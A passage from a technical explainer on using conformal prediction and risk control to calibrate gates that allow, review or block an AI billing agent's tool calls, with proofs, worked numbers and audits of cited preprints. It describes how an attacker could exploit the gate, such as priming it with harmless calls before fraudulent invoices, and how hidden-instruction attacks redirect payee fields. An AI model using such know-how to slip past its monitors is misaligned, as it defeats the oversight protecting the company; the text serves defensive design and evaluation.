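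$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens later intervals. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows in three steps.

1. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the interval covers the whole range and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. One step is always smaller than γ, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below −γ.
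2. When $\alpha_t$ is above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore never exceeds 1 + γ.
3. Adding up the updates over T calls gives $\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\,(T\alpha-\sum_t \text{err}_t)$.

Rearranging the last equation and applying the two limits gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

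With γ = 0.005 and $\alpha_t$ starting at 0.10, the right-hand side is 181/T. The gap between the actual and the permitted miss rate is therefore at most 0.18 after 1,000 calls and 0.018 after 10,000. The limit is tighter for too many misses than for too few. Since $\alpha_t$ can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting value, the number of misses never exceeds the permitted number by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21.

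The proof assumes nothing about the calls or the scorer, so the bound holds even if the weights change after every call and the residuals are out of date. The company could apply ACI directly to its blended score or combine ACI with COMA. For the combination, Gasparin and Ramdas show that if each signal has its own adjustable $\alpha_t$, the long-run miss rate is at most 2α, under a similar condition on misses and weights. If all signals share one $\alpha_t$, updated using the misses of the merged interval, the ordinary ACI guarantee applies.

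Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on predictions of stock market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below the 90% target, while ACI's coverage, averaged over two years at a time, stayed close to it. They chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

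### What a long-run average allows

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the stream. Misses can come in clusters. Starting from an $\alpha_t$ of 0.10, ACI can miss 23 times in a row before the interval covers the whole range. If all 23 missed calls are payments to thieves, they make up almost a quarter of the billing company's harms for the month.

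The cluster of misses can be much longer after a quiet period, because every hit raises $\alpha_t$. When $\alpha_t$ is near its upper limit, ACI can miss about 220 times in a row. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many easy, harmless calls before sending the fraudulent invoices.

Useless intervals can also reach the coverage target. *Multi-model Ensemble Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Environments* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2024) describes a method that produces the full range 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. ACI can do something similar when harms are rare. In the earlier example, where all harmless calls score 0.05 and all harmful ones 0.40, a margin of 0.05 misses only the 1% of calls that are harmful. This is below the permitted 10%, so $\alpha_t$ keeps rising. It reaches 1 after about 2,000 calls, and from then on about one harmless call in eleven gets an empty interval.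 These empty intervals raise the miss rate to 10%, but ACI still misses every harmful call.

Capping $\alpha_t$ at 0.10 prevents the empty intervals and keeps a quiet period from allowing long clusters of misses. The limit of 21 extra misses still holds because the cap only lowers $\alpha_t$. But the cap removes the lower limit on the miss rate, so intervals may be wider than necessary.

The cap doesn't help ACI cover rare harms. To cover them, the company can use outcome-wise coverage with a separate $\alpha_t$ for harmful calls and update it only when someone records a harm. With γ = 0.05, the method misses at most 3 harms beyond the permitted 10%, or at most 13 of the first 100 recorded. After three misses in a row, however, it keeps harm as a possible outcome for every call until about seven more harms are recorded. If the gate sends all such calls to review, the company has to review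 every call for about two days.

### Several step sizes at once

A small step size γ makes the intervals adapt slowly to a change, and a large one makes them fluctuate when nothing has changed. The best γ depends on how fast conditions are changing, which the company doesn't know. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) therefore runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and weights each copy by its past performance, as in prediction with expert advice. Gibbs and Candès first called the method FACI and later DtACI, for dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference.

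After each outcome, DtACI finds $\beta_t$, the largest miss rate at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. It then gives each copy a pinball loss $\ell$, equal to (1 − α) times the amount by which the copy's value exceeded $\beta_t$, or α times the amount by which it fell short.

Each copy's weight shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\ell}$, as in Hedge, and then all copies share a small part of the total weight, as in fixed share. The interval uses the weighted average of the copies' values.

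Suppose two copies with equal weights have values of 0.10 and 0.20, and an outcome arrives with $\beta_t$ = 0.05. Both copies missed, with losses of 0.045 and 0.135. With the settings recommended for α = 0.10 and eight step sizes (an η of about 2.8 and a shared part of 0.001), the more cautious copy's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

The regret bound applies to any stretch of calls of a chosen length, which is 500 in the experiments. Compared with the best sequence of values in hindsight, the average extra loss over L calls is of the order

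$$\sqrt{\frac{\log L}{L}}+\sqrt{\frac{V}{L}},$$

where V is the total distance that the best value moves during those calls. If conditions barely change, V is close to 0 and only the first term matters.

In simulations with sudden changes, DtACI adjusted its step size faster than AgACI, an earlier method that gives old and recent losses similar importance. DtACI did slightly worse when nothing changed, because it never settles on a single value. It also loses ACI's exact long-run guarantee unless η and the shared part shrink to zero over time, and shrinking them would make it slow to react again. With constant settings, the long-run miss rate was slightly off target, though Gibbs and Candès consider the difference too small to matter in practice.

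DtACI still requires choosing the length of the stretch. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) removes that choice with SAOCP, whose regret bound covers stretches of every length at once. SAOCP starts a new copy of the learner at every call. Hajihashemi and Shen explain that each copy's lifetime is a constant g times the largest power of two that divides the number of the call at which it starts. With g = 8, the copy that starts at call 7 lasts 8 calls, and the one from call 1,024 lasts 8,192. At most about 100 copies are active at call 10,000.

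In the pseudocode in *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes a software package for these methods, each new copy starts from the latest threshold. It normally gains influence only if it has done better than the blend of all copies. A short-lived copy can take over soon after a change because it doesn't carry a long record of losses from earlier conditions. The original version adjusts the interval's width directly, while *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adapts it to adjust $\alpha_t$. Hajihashemi and Shen also let each copy choose among several prediction models, and the billing company's five signals could serve as those models.

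### Changes in the calls, the agent and the attackers

The right response depends on what has changed. Sometimes only the mix of calls changes. The billing assistant's margin of 0.25 covers all the routine calls but only half the payments, so if payments rise from 20% to 40% of its calls at the end of a quarter, coverage drops to 80%. Calibrating payments and routine calls separately solves this, because each group keeps its own coverage whatever the mix.

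The company can also reweight the calibration records to match the new mix, so that each payment counts twice and each routine call 0.75 times. The common margin then rises to about 0.375 and coverage returns to 90%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues developed this approach for cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't. Barber and colleagues note that it requires knowing, or closely estimating, how much more or less common each kind of input has become. The company can do this for two types of call by counting them, but the change is much harder to estimate for the text of emails.

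An update to the agent's model can change both which calls the agent makes and how often a given kind of call does harm. The company usually knows when the update happens, so it can treat the update as an abrupt change and stop using earlier calibration records. It could also use the new version in a random sample of runs and collect outcomes before switching fully.

In a workshop poster at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Gao and colleagues tracked forecast intervals for the quality scores of 50 agents around such updates. The scores combine benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and the health of the surrounding software project, and don't measure harm from single actions. After a release of Windsurf, a coding agent, ACI widened its intervals by 35% within six hours, and they returned to normal over the next 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage during that time.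 In quiet periods, the ACI intervals were 8% wider than those from split conformal prediction.

The paper charts only this one release and doesn't report the step size. With γ = 0.005 and the study's target of 80%, six misses in a row would lower $\alpha_t$ by only 0.024, which is probably too little to explain a widening of 35%, so the step may have been much larger. The study's scores also update every hour without anyone judging them, whereas the billing company waits weeks to learn whether a call did harm.

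Attackers are the hardest case because they respond to the scorer. Records of last week's fraud may be a poor guide to the next attempt, and no one can estimate in advance how the mix will change. ACI still limits the total number of misses, but an attacker can choose which calls those misses fall on. The company therefore still needs firm rules for large payments, however it sets its intervals.

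### Late and missing outcomes

ACI's proof assumes that each outcome arrives before the next call, but the billing company always has about 10,000 outcomes outstanding. Even if every call in the first month missed, ACI would not update until the month was over, so the limit on extra misses rises from 21 to about 9,000.

A delay can also make the intervals swing widely. Suppose a change doubles the miss rate from 10% to 20%. The first outcomes from after the change arrive a month later, and within about 200 calls they push $\alpha_t$ below 0. Every interval then runs from 0 to 1 and the gate sends every call to review, but outcomes from the previous month keep arriving and push $\alpha_t$ down to about −4.9. It takes about another month of hits to bring $\alpha_t$ back up, so the gate sends every call to review for roughly two months. A much smaller γ would avoid this swing but take months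 to correct the coverage.

When the gate holds a call, no one learns what the call would have done. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related problem in which an adversary may choose the data. In conformal prediction, semi-bandit feedback usually means that the learner receives the outcome if its interval contains it, and otherwise receives only the fact that the interval missed.

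The method divides the possible thresholds into a fine grid and treats the choice among them as a bandit problem, in which the learner observes only the loss of the option it chose. It builds on EXP3.P, a randomised relative of Hedge designed for such problems. A plain bandit algorithm would learn about one threshold at a time, but with intervals, one result also gives information about other thresholds. If a margin of 0.25 misses, every smaller margin would have missed too. If it covers the outcome, the learner observes that outcome and can compute the loss of every margin. The paper introduces a loss for which low regret implies long-run coverage close to the target. Low regret on the ordinary pinball loss doesn't imply this against an adversary.

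The semi-bandit guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a gate, which produces a different kind of feedback. When the upper end of the interval is below 0.5, the call runs and the billing company sees the outcome, whether or not the interval contained it. Otherwise, the gate holds the call and the company sees no outcome. As the intervals widen, the company therefore learns less about whether they need to be so wide.

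The company can restore the missing feedback by reviewing a random sample of all calls, including those the gate held, and updating ACI only on the reviewed calls. A 2% sample means 200 reviews a month, or about 33 hours of work. If reviewers judge each call before the next enters the sample, the feedback has no delay. With γ = 0.05, the intervals then miss at most 3 reviewed calls more than the permitted 10%, which is at most 23 of the first 200. The miss rate among all calls should be close to the rate in the sample, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points after a month. Reviewers can overlook the same hidden harms here as in any other review, so the company should still compare their judgments with the outcomes that arrive after 30 days.

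## Deciding to allow, review or block an action

The simplest gate compares the upper end of a call's interval with two cut-offs, such as Vaara's defaults of 0.3 for allowing and 0.7 for blocking, and sends calls that fall between them to a reviewer. The double refund's interval had an upper end of 0.45, so Vaara's defaults would have sent it to a reviewer, but the billing company's single cut-off of 0.5 let it run.

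The upper end of a call's interval can be high because the call looks dangerous or because the scorer has little data on calls like it. A new scorer without calibration records gives every call an interval from 0 to 1, so a gate that blocks calls with a high upper end would block everything, even invoice lookups. The company can instead block only calls whose lower end is high, and send calls with wide intervals to a person for review. A payment with an interval from 0.25 to 0.75 would then go to review.

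Coverage puts only a weak limit on the harm that such a gate lets through. When outcomes are 0 or 1, every harmful call that runs is a miss, because its outcome of 1 lies above the upper end. The share of calls that run and do harm therefore can't exceed the miss rate. But as the earlier example with rare harms showed, a 10% miss rate can include all of the month's harms, and setting α low enough to prevent this can make the gate hold every call.

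### Cut-offs from costs

The right cut-offs depend on what each mistake costs. Let p be a call's calibrated probability of harm, H the loss if it does harm, R the cost of a review including the delay, and B the cost of blocking a harmless call. If reviewers are always right, allowing the call costs pH on average, reviewing it costs R, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Allowing is cheaper than reviewing when

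$$p<\frac{R}{H},$$

and blocking is cheaper than reviewing when

$$p>1-\frac{R}{B}.$$

The table applies these rules to three kinds of call, with invented costs.

| Call | Harm (H) | Review (R) | Wrong block (B) | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €180 refund | €180 | €6 | €40 | 3.3% | 85% |
| €5,000 payment | €5,000 | €6 | €200 | 0.12% | 97% |
| Reminder | €5 | €6 | €1 | 17% | 17% |

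Reviewing a reminder costs more than the harm it could prevent, so the gate should only allow or block it, with a single cut-off at B/(B + H). The company should review the €5,000 payment unless it has good evidence that the risk is below 0.12%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,500 similar payments without any harm.

If the gate used calibrated probabilities, cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 would be right for calls where a harm and a wrong block each cost about 3.3 times as much as a review. That may be true of some calls, but it is unlikely to be true of payments.

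Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of harmful calls, a review prevents less harm, and the lower cut-off for refunds rises from 3.3% to 4.2%. Uncertainty about p also matters when p is close to a cut-off. In the earlier table of harm rates, calls rated between 0.2 and 0.4 had an observed rate of 2.4% and an upper limit of 3.4%. With the 3.3% cut-off, a gate that uses the observed rate would allow a €180 refund in that group, while a more cautious gate that uses the upper limit would review it.

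If staff can't review all the calls sent to them, they should start with those that have the largest expected losses, not the highest probabilities of loss. A €5,000 payment with a 1% risk has an expected loss of €50, compared with €18 for a €180 refund with a 10% risk.

### Conformal risk control

Cost-based cut-offs minimise average cost if the estimates are right, but they don't guarantee any limit on harm. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three colleagues developed, sets a threshold that does. Let τ be the highest score at which a call may run, and let β be the harm limit. The loss of calibration record i is its outcome if the call would run at that threshold, and 0 otherwise:

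$$L_i(\tau)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } s_i\le\tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } s_i>\tau.\end{cases}$$

The method chooses the largest candidate threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)\right)\le\beta.$$

The expected loss on the next call is then at most β. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main assumptions behind this bound. The calibration records and the new call must be exchangeable, and the loss must be monotone, which here means that a higher threshold never reduces it. The loss must also have a known maximum, which is 1 in this case.

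1. Imagine a threshold τ* calculated with the new call's true outcome included. It treats all n + 1 records alike, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new call equals the expected average loss, which is at most β.
2. The real method doesn't know the new outcome, so it adds 1, the worst possible loss. Its threshold is therefore never higher than τ*.
3. By monotonicity, a lower threshold can't let more harm through, so the limit also holds for the real threshold.

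Feng and colleagues give a shorter proof for CORA, their gate for phone agents. The proof applies exchangeability directly to the real threshold. This step is invalid because the real threshold depends on the calibration records but not on the new call, though the result is correct.

With 999 calibration records and a harm limit of 1%, the sum plus 1 can be at most 10, so the threshold can let through at most 9 harmful records. The threshold must be below the tenth-lowest score among harmful records, because a call that scores exactly at the threshold runs.

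For the billing assistant, this limit would do almost nothing. Only 1% of its calls are harmful, so a random sample of 999 contains about ten harmful calls. Nearly half of such samples contain nine or fewer, and then the gate lets every call run. A limit of 0.2% would be more useful, but with 999 records it permits only one harmful record, so the threshold depends on the score of a single call. With 4,999 records, it would again permit nine harmful records. As with intervals, the gate needs a minimum number of records, here 1/β − 1, which is 499 for a limit of 0.2%. With fewer, it lets nothing run.

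The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. If harm is common enough for the 1% limit to matter, about nine in ten sets of 999 records give a true rate between 0.5% and 1.6%. Rahman and colleagues describe a stricter version that uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to keep the true rate within the limit at a chosen confidence level. For 95% confidence, this version permits 4 harmful records instead of 9, and it requires the records to be independent.

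Here too, the calibration records must include reviewed calls that an earlier gate held, since a higher threshold would let some of them run.

### What the threshold released in the CORA tests

Feng and colleagues' preprint reports a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a harm limit of 5%. Conformal risk control set the threshold at 0.952. The gate held back 10.05% of steps, and 2.42% of all steps both ran and did harm. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the gate held back 10.98% and the harm rate was 1.86%. The conformal threshold let ten more steps run, six of which were harmful. That trade would be worthwhile only if an interruption were more than 60% as bad as a harm.

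The method doesn't account for this trade-off because it always takes the largest threshold within the limit. *ToolChain-CRC* proposes choosing the threshold within the limit that minimises the harm rate plus c times the share of cases held back, where c is the cost of an intervention divided by the cost of a harm. For the €180 refund, c is 6/180, or about 0.033. This choice can only lower the threshold, so the guarantee still holds. A company can therefore set its cut-offs from costs and use conformal risk control to set their upper limit.

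In another experiment in the same preprint, with the same threshold and apparently the same 1,075 steps, the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit. Compared with the first experiment, 36 more steps ran, and the number of harmful steps that ran was 35 higher. The second experiment probably included steps that the first model held and the second model, which recommends what to do with held steps, then released. The guarantee covers only the first model's threshold. If the billing company's reviewers or another program can release a held call, their errors add to the harm that the limit allows.

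### Harm per proposed action and per allowed action

The limit β applies to the share of all *proposed* actions that are both harmful and allowed to run. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate allows 20, of which 10 are harmful, the harm per proposed action is 1%, but the harm per allowed action is 50%. A gate can meet a low limit on harm per proposed action by blocking nearly everything. Feng and colleagues' formula limits harm per proposed action, but they write that a limit of 1% ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, and autonomous actions are only those that run.

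The distinction changes the result of the paper's main comparison. The paper compared CORA with several agents, including AutoGLM without a safeguard, on the steps of 150 harmful tasks.

| | AutoGLM alone | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that ran | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Harm per proposed step | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harm per step that ran | 6.42% | 5.34% |

CORA does worse by the first measure of harm and better by the second. The exact figures are doubtful, because dividing harm per proposed step by the share of steps that ran gives 8.1% and 5.5%, which don't match the reported values. For three of the eight systems compared, the reported harm per step that ran is lower than the harm per proposed step, which is impossible under the preprint's definitions.

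The false alarm rate also depends on the test. CORA intervened on 0.42% of steps in 150 benign tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote themselves. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, it detected 76% of unsafe cases but flagged 54% of safe ones.

Harm per allowed action is harder to limit because it isn't monotone. In the example with 1,000 actions, a higher threshold might let 480 more harmless actions run, and the rate would fall from 50% to 2%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) handles this by testing thresholds in order, from strict to lenient. At each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence limit on the harm rate among the outputs that would be allowed. It stops at the first threshold where this limit exceeds the target and uses the one before it. Because it stops at the first failure, it doesn't need to correct for testing multiple thresholds.

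The number of records needed depends on the confidence limit used. If none of the allowed calls caused harm, showing with 90% confidence that the harm rate is at most 1% takes about 15,000 calls with the Hoeffding limit and 700 with the empirical Bernstein limit, two of the methods Kotte compares. The Clopper–Pearson limit needs only 230, but it works only for outcomes of 0 or 1.

Kotte also gives the smallest share of cases that any gate must hold back to reach a target. If a share μ of all proposed actions is harmful and the gate is to keep harm per allowed action at or below β, it has to hold at least

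$$\frac{\mu-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

A perfect scorer reaches this minimum by holding only harmful actions. The billing company would need to hold at least 0.8% of calls, or 80 a month, to cut the harm rate among allowed calls from 1% to 0.2%. A real scorer would hold many more, since some of the calls it holds would be harmless.

Prinster and colleagues extend conformal risk control to losses that aren't monotone. Their version starts at the safest setting and loosens it, stopping before the average loss first exceeds the limit. They use it to limit the share of false claims among those a model keeps in its medical answers. This share resembles harm per allowed action. The guarantee also requires that replacing one calibration record barely affects the result.

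### A guarantee for each decision

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, aim for coverage that holds separately for each decision. They call a decision an "action", so a gate's actions would be allow, review and block.

The method makes a set of possible outcomes for each case and chooses the decision whose worst result within that set is least bad. If harm is worse than a review, the gate would allow a call only when the set excludes harm. Coverage of 95% among allowed calls then means that at most 5% of them are harmful. The billing company would need a much stricter target, because only 1% of its calls are harmful even without the gate.

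The prediction sets determine the decisions, so the company can't sort its calibration records by decision before it has the sets. Zhu and colleagues instead fit one threshold per decision jointly, and refit the thresholds for each possible outcome of the new case, as in full conformal prediction. The guarantee holds if the records are exchangeable and the list of decisions is fixed.

The tests of the method covered chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and film recommendations, but not agents. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, it was the only method in the X-ray comparison that reached the target for every decision. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, so they excluded very little. The marginal method it improves on was hardly more informative, with an average of 3.25 diagnoses.

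### Separate limits for risky fields

A limit can also miss harm in one part of a call, such as the account number in the redirected invoice payment. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content, and run conformal risk control separately for each role.

In their data, target fields make up about 12% of all fields. If a gate limits violations to 1% of all fields and every violation is in a target field, about 8% of target fields can be violated. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions, a gate with a 10% limit on all fields let through every attacked target field and still met its limit, because only 2.9% of all fields were violated.

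Their July 2026 preprint replays recorded runs of six language models, so the agents can't react when the gate changes or rejects something. The table shows average results when the gate rejects calls with flagged fields.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Benign fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
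| One conformal limit for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The separate limits stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than a third as many tasks as without a gate. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values, instead of rejecting the call, raised completion to 25.2%. The fixed threshold reached 32.3% with the same restoration, so a company that can tolerate a 2% attack success rate might prefer it. That threshold is a simplified imitation of the existing system PACT, so the comparison doesn't show how well PACT works.

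Splitting the records by role also leaves fewer records for each limit. Each calibration set contained at most 22 credential fields, too few to support a limit below about 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee covers the group as a whole but not credentials alone.

The protection a limit gives also depends on how common attacks are. In these benchmarks, 85% to 94% of the target fields were under attack. If only one payee field in 1,000 is under attack, a gate can satisfy a 1% limit even if every attack succeeds. Rahman and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate on attacked fields only, much as outcome-wise coverage uses harmful records for its harmful side. The billing company would then need at least 99 recorded attacks for a 1% limit. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the field values, so the agent could still choose the wrong tool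 or make calls in a harmful order.

### Limits for whole runs

A low harm rate per step can still mean a high rate per run. If each step has a 1% chance of doing harm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a run of 50 steps is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But steps in a run usually depend on each other, so the company can't work out how many of its runs do harm from the rate per step alone. With the same 1% rate per step, the share of harmful runs could be as low as 1%, if every step in those runs did harm, or as high as 50%, if no run had more than one harmful step.

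*ToolChain-CRC*, a preprint from June 2026, treats each run as one calibration record, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way as long as the runs are exchangeable. It combines the step scores into a run score with a noisy-or, the rule that DreamGuard uses, and applies conformal risk control to that score. The noisy-or gives long runs high scores even if every step scores low. Ten steps that each score 0.02 give a run score of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.18, and 50 give 0.64. A company whose runs vary a lot in length could calibrate short and long runs separately.

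Calibrating by run also leaves fewer records. If the billing assistant makes ten calls per run, its 10,000 calls are 1,000 runs. Between 10 and 100 of these are harmful, depending on how many of the month's 100 harms occur in the same runs.

A larger problem is that the method counts a stopped run as having no loss. This works for an agent that answers questions, because the system can withhold a bad answer, but an agent that makes payments may have already paid a thief by the time its run score crosses the threshold. The billing company should count a loss whenever a harmful call runs before the gate stops the run. If it computes the loss by replaying recorded runs, a higher threshold can only let more calls through, so the loss stays monotone and the guarantee still applies. The gate then has to check the run score before each call, and that score has to include the call about to run.

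The main test in *ToolChain-CRC* used an agent that retrieves Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset, and sometimes calls a counting tool. The tools were scripted, and the test used no commercial language model. The target was for at most 8% of all runs to contain a failure and still pass the gate. After the researchers made retrieval and tool use harder, a gate that checked only the final answer let through failures in 35.5% of runs and stopped 56.4% of runs. A fixed threshold on the run score let through failures in 22.9%. The full method, which also gives more weight to similar past runs and is stricter when there are few of them, let through failures in 5.5% of runs but stopped 86.4% of runs.

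Only 13.6% of runs passed the gate, and about 40% of those contained a failure. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the harder runs. By Kotte's formula, any gate would have had to stop at least 91% of those harder runs to keep the failure rate among accepted runs at 8%. When retrieval fails this often, it should be improved before the gate is.

### Thresholds after a change

All these limits can fail when conditions change. Kotte's preprint reports "60–88% violation rates" for fixed conformal thresholds when the data shifts. These are percentages of experimental settings, not of outputs. A setting, such as one model on one dataset, counts as a violation if the error rate among the outputs that passed exceeds the target. The rate was 60% (15 of 25 settings) when the test data came later in the dataset than the calibration data, and 88% (14 of 16) when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on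 another.

The shift experiments tested name extraction and question answering, with no agent actions. The change of dataset was also severe, since 40% to 84% of the new outputs were wrong and the target was 10%. To reach that target, any method had to hold back at least a third of the outputs in the easiest case and 82% in the hardest. Without a shift, none of the settings that passed certification exceeded its target in the main test, though at most 80 of 716 passed.

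Adaptive conformal inference reduced the number of settings that failed over time from 15 to one, but it failed in 14 of 16 settings when the dataset changed. Kotte's printed update rule moves the threshold in the wrong direction, so too many errors make it easier for an output to pass. If the code has the same mistake, these results are weak evidence about adaptive thresholds. A separate monitor, which receives the outcome of every output, including those it holds back, met the target in all 16 settings. Kotte proves that a method that receives outcomes only for the outputs it releases cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary shift unless it releases nothing. This gives the billing company another reason to review a random sample of blocked calls.

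Recalibration brings violations back under the limit, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks that don't copy the attacker's text word for word. A fixed threshold they had set on copied text let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, when the limit was 2%. Recalibrating with separate limits for each role cut the rate to 0.04%. But with the weakest detector, the gate changed or blocked 84% of benign fields.

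Some changes come from the company itself, such as an update to the agent's model. Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control (ICML 2026) limits how far a new version may depart from an older one that is known to be safe. For each action, it divides the new version's probability of taking that action by the old version's. If the old billing assistant pays without asking in 2% of cases involving an unfamiliar account and the new one does so in 10%, the ratio is 5, so each past payment of this kind counts five times in the estimate of the new version's harm.

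The method then uses the old version's records to choose a cap on this ratio that keeps the expected harm below the limit. When the new version proposes an action whose ratio exceeds the cap, the system rejects it with some probability and draws another. Raising the cap moves the agent's behavior from nearly that of the old version to nearly that of the new one.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing data to learn from and on designing biological molecules, but not on agents that call tools. In the molecule experiments, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. The method needs the probability of each action under both versions, and a company that rents its model from a provider may not be able to get these probabilities. It also assumes the environment stays the same, so it can account for a change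 in how often the assistant pays new accounts, but not for thieves who change their invoices in response.

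## Checking a scorer that claims these guarantees

An auditor starts by writing down the exact claim, because "90% coverage" can mean several things. For the billing assistant, a precise claim would be that at least 90% of all the calls it proposed in September had an outcome inside the interval the scorer issued before the call. The written claim has to specify that held calls count, that outcomes are 0 or 1, and that the company reads them off its records after 30 days. Counting only calls that ran, or counting runs instead of calls, would give a different number. The claim also has to specify the kind of guarantee, since split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage over calibration sets and adaptive conformal inference guarantees average coverage over time. If nobody fixes these details before seeing results, a vendor can pick whichever version the scorer meets.

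The auditor then replays the log in time order through a copy of the scorer. For each call, the copy computes the score and interval using only the outcomes the company had released by then. Giving it every outcome immediately would overstate the scorer's performance, because the real scorer waited 30 days for them. The replayed scores should match the logged ones to within rounding. If they don't, the company was running different weights or code from what it described.

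A replay can also test the regret bound. With squared error, five signals and η at 0.5, Hedge's regret can't exceed 3.2, whatever the outcomes are, if each one arrives before the next call. If a replay without delay ends with a regret of 5, the code doesn't follow the stated rule.

If coverage is low, replaying the runs again in random order helps explain why. Coverage of 85% in the true order and 90% after shuffling suggests that something changed over time, as in Barber and colleagues' electricity data.

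### What to measure

Suppose outcomes are 0 or 1, the margin is 0.25, and the gate allows calls whose interval has an upper end below 0.5. Reviewers supply outcomes for the calls the gate holds. An audit of one month's calls might find the following.

| Calls | Number | Coverage | Average width | Sent to review | Harmful calls that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.34 | 940 | 70 |
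| Routine | 8,000 | 97.6% | 0.31 | 170 | 20 |
| Payments and refunds | 2,000 | 59.5% | 0.44 | 770 | 50 |
| Harmful | 100 | 10.0% | 0.40 | 30 | 70 |

Overall coverage is exactly on target at 90.0%, yet 70 of the 100 harmful calls ran. The scorer did better than random selection, since the 940 calls it sent for review included 30 harmful ones and 940 picked at random would have included about nine. But the reviews took about 157 hours, and a buyer who saw only the coverage figure wouldn't know how many harmful calls ran or how much review time was needed.

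The auditor needs the same table for each period. Coverage of 96%, 94% and 80% in three successive months averages 90%, but the third month matters most to the company now. If the scorer adapts its margin, the auditor should also group calls by the margin used. Otherwise, a scorer could give half its calls an interval from 0 to 1, cover only 80% of the rest, and still report 90% coverage. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, from 2022, presents a method intended to achieve coverage at each threshold value as well as within each group of cases.

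Testing too many slices produces false alarms. Twenty tools over twelve months make 240 slices, and about 12 of them will fail a test at the 5% level even if nothing is wrong. It is better to pick a few slices in advance, such as payments, and treat failures in the others as leads to investigate.

### Comparing the learned weights with simpler ones

To check whether reweighting was worth the trouble, which these measures don't show, the auditor replays three simpler scorers on the same stream, with the same waiting period and calibration rule. One weights all signals equally, one uses only the signal that turned out best, and one is a logistic regression refitted every month. Nobody could have known the best signal in advance, so a fair comparison also includes a scorer that uses whichever signal had the lowest loss up to each point. The auditor then gives each scorer a cut-off, chosen on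 earlier data, that sends about the same number of calls to review, and counts the harmful calls that still run.

One month of data is rarely enough to tell which scorer is better. Suppose the learned weights let 70 harms through in a month and equal weights let 73 through, with nine harms stopped only by the learned weights and six only by equal weights. If the harms are independent, the difference of three has a standard deviation of about √(9 + 6), or 3.9. Over a year at the same rates, the difference would be 36 with a standard deviation of 13, which is fairly good evidence that the learned weights are better. Equal weights often match fitted ones in forecasting, so they should be the default until the learned weights are shown to do better.

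A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to another scorer, so a close result needs the run-randomised test described earlier.

### Is 87% too low?

Suppose the company promises 90% coverage and sets its margin from 199 calibration records. The auditor then finds that the intervals contain 870 of the next 1,000 outcomes. If each interval had an independent 90% chance of being right, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.0095. The shortfall of three percentage points would then be 3.2 standard errors, and one that large would happen by chance about 0.1% of the time.

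That calculation is wrong for this purpose, because all 1,000 intervals share one margin. If the calibration set was unlucky, it affects every one of them, and the coverage from a set of 199 already varies with a standard deviation of 0.021. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of the number covered when n exchangeable records without ties set the margin for m new cases. It is a beta-binomial distribution. With $c=k/(n+1)$, the standard deviation of the share covered is

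$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n+2}\left(1+\frac{n+1}{m}\right)}.$$

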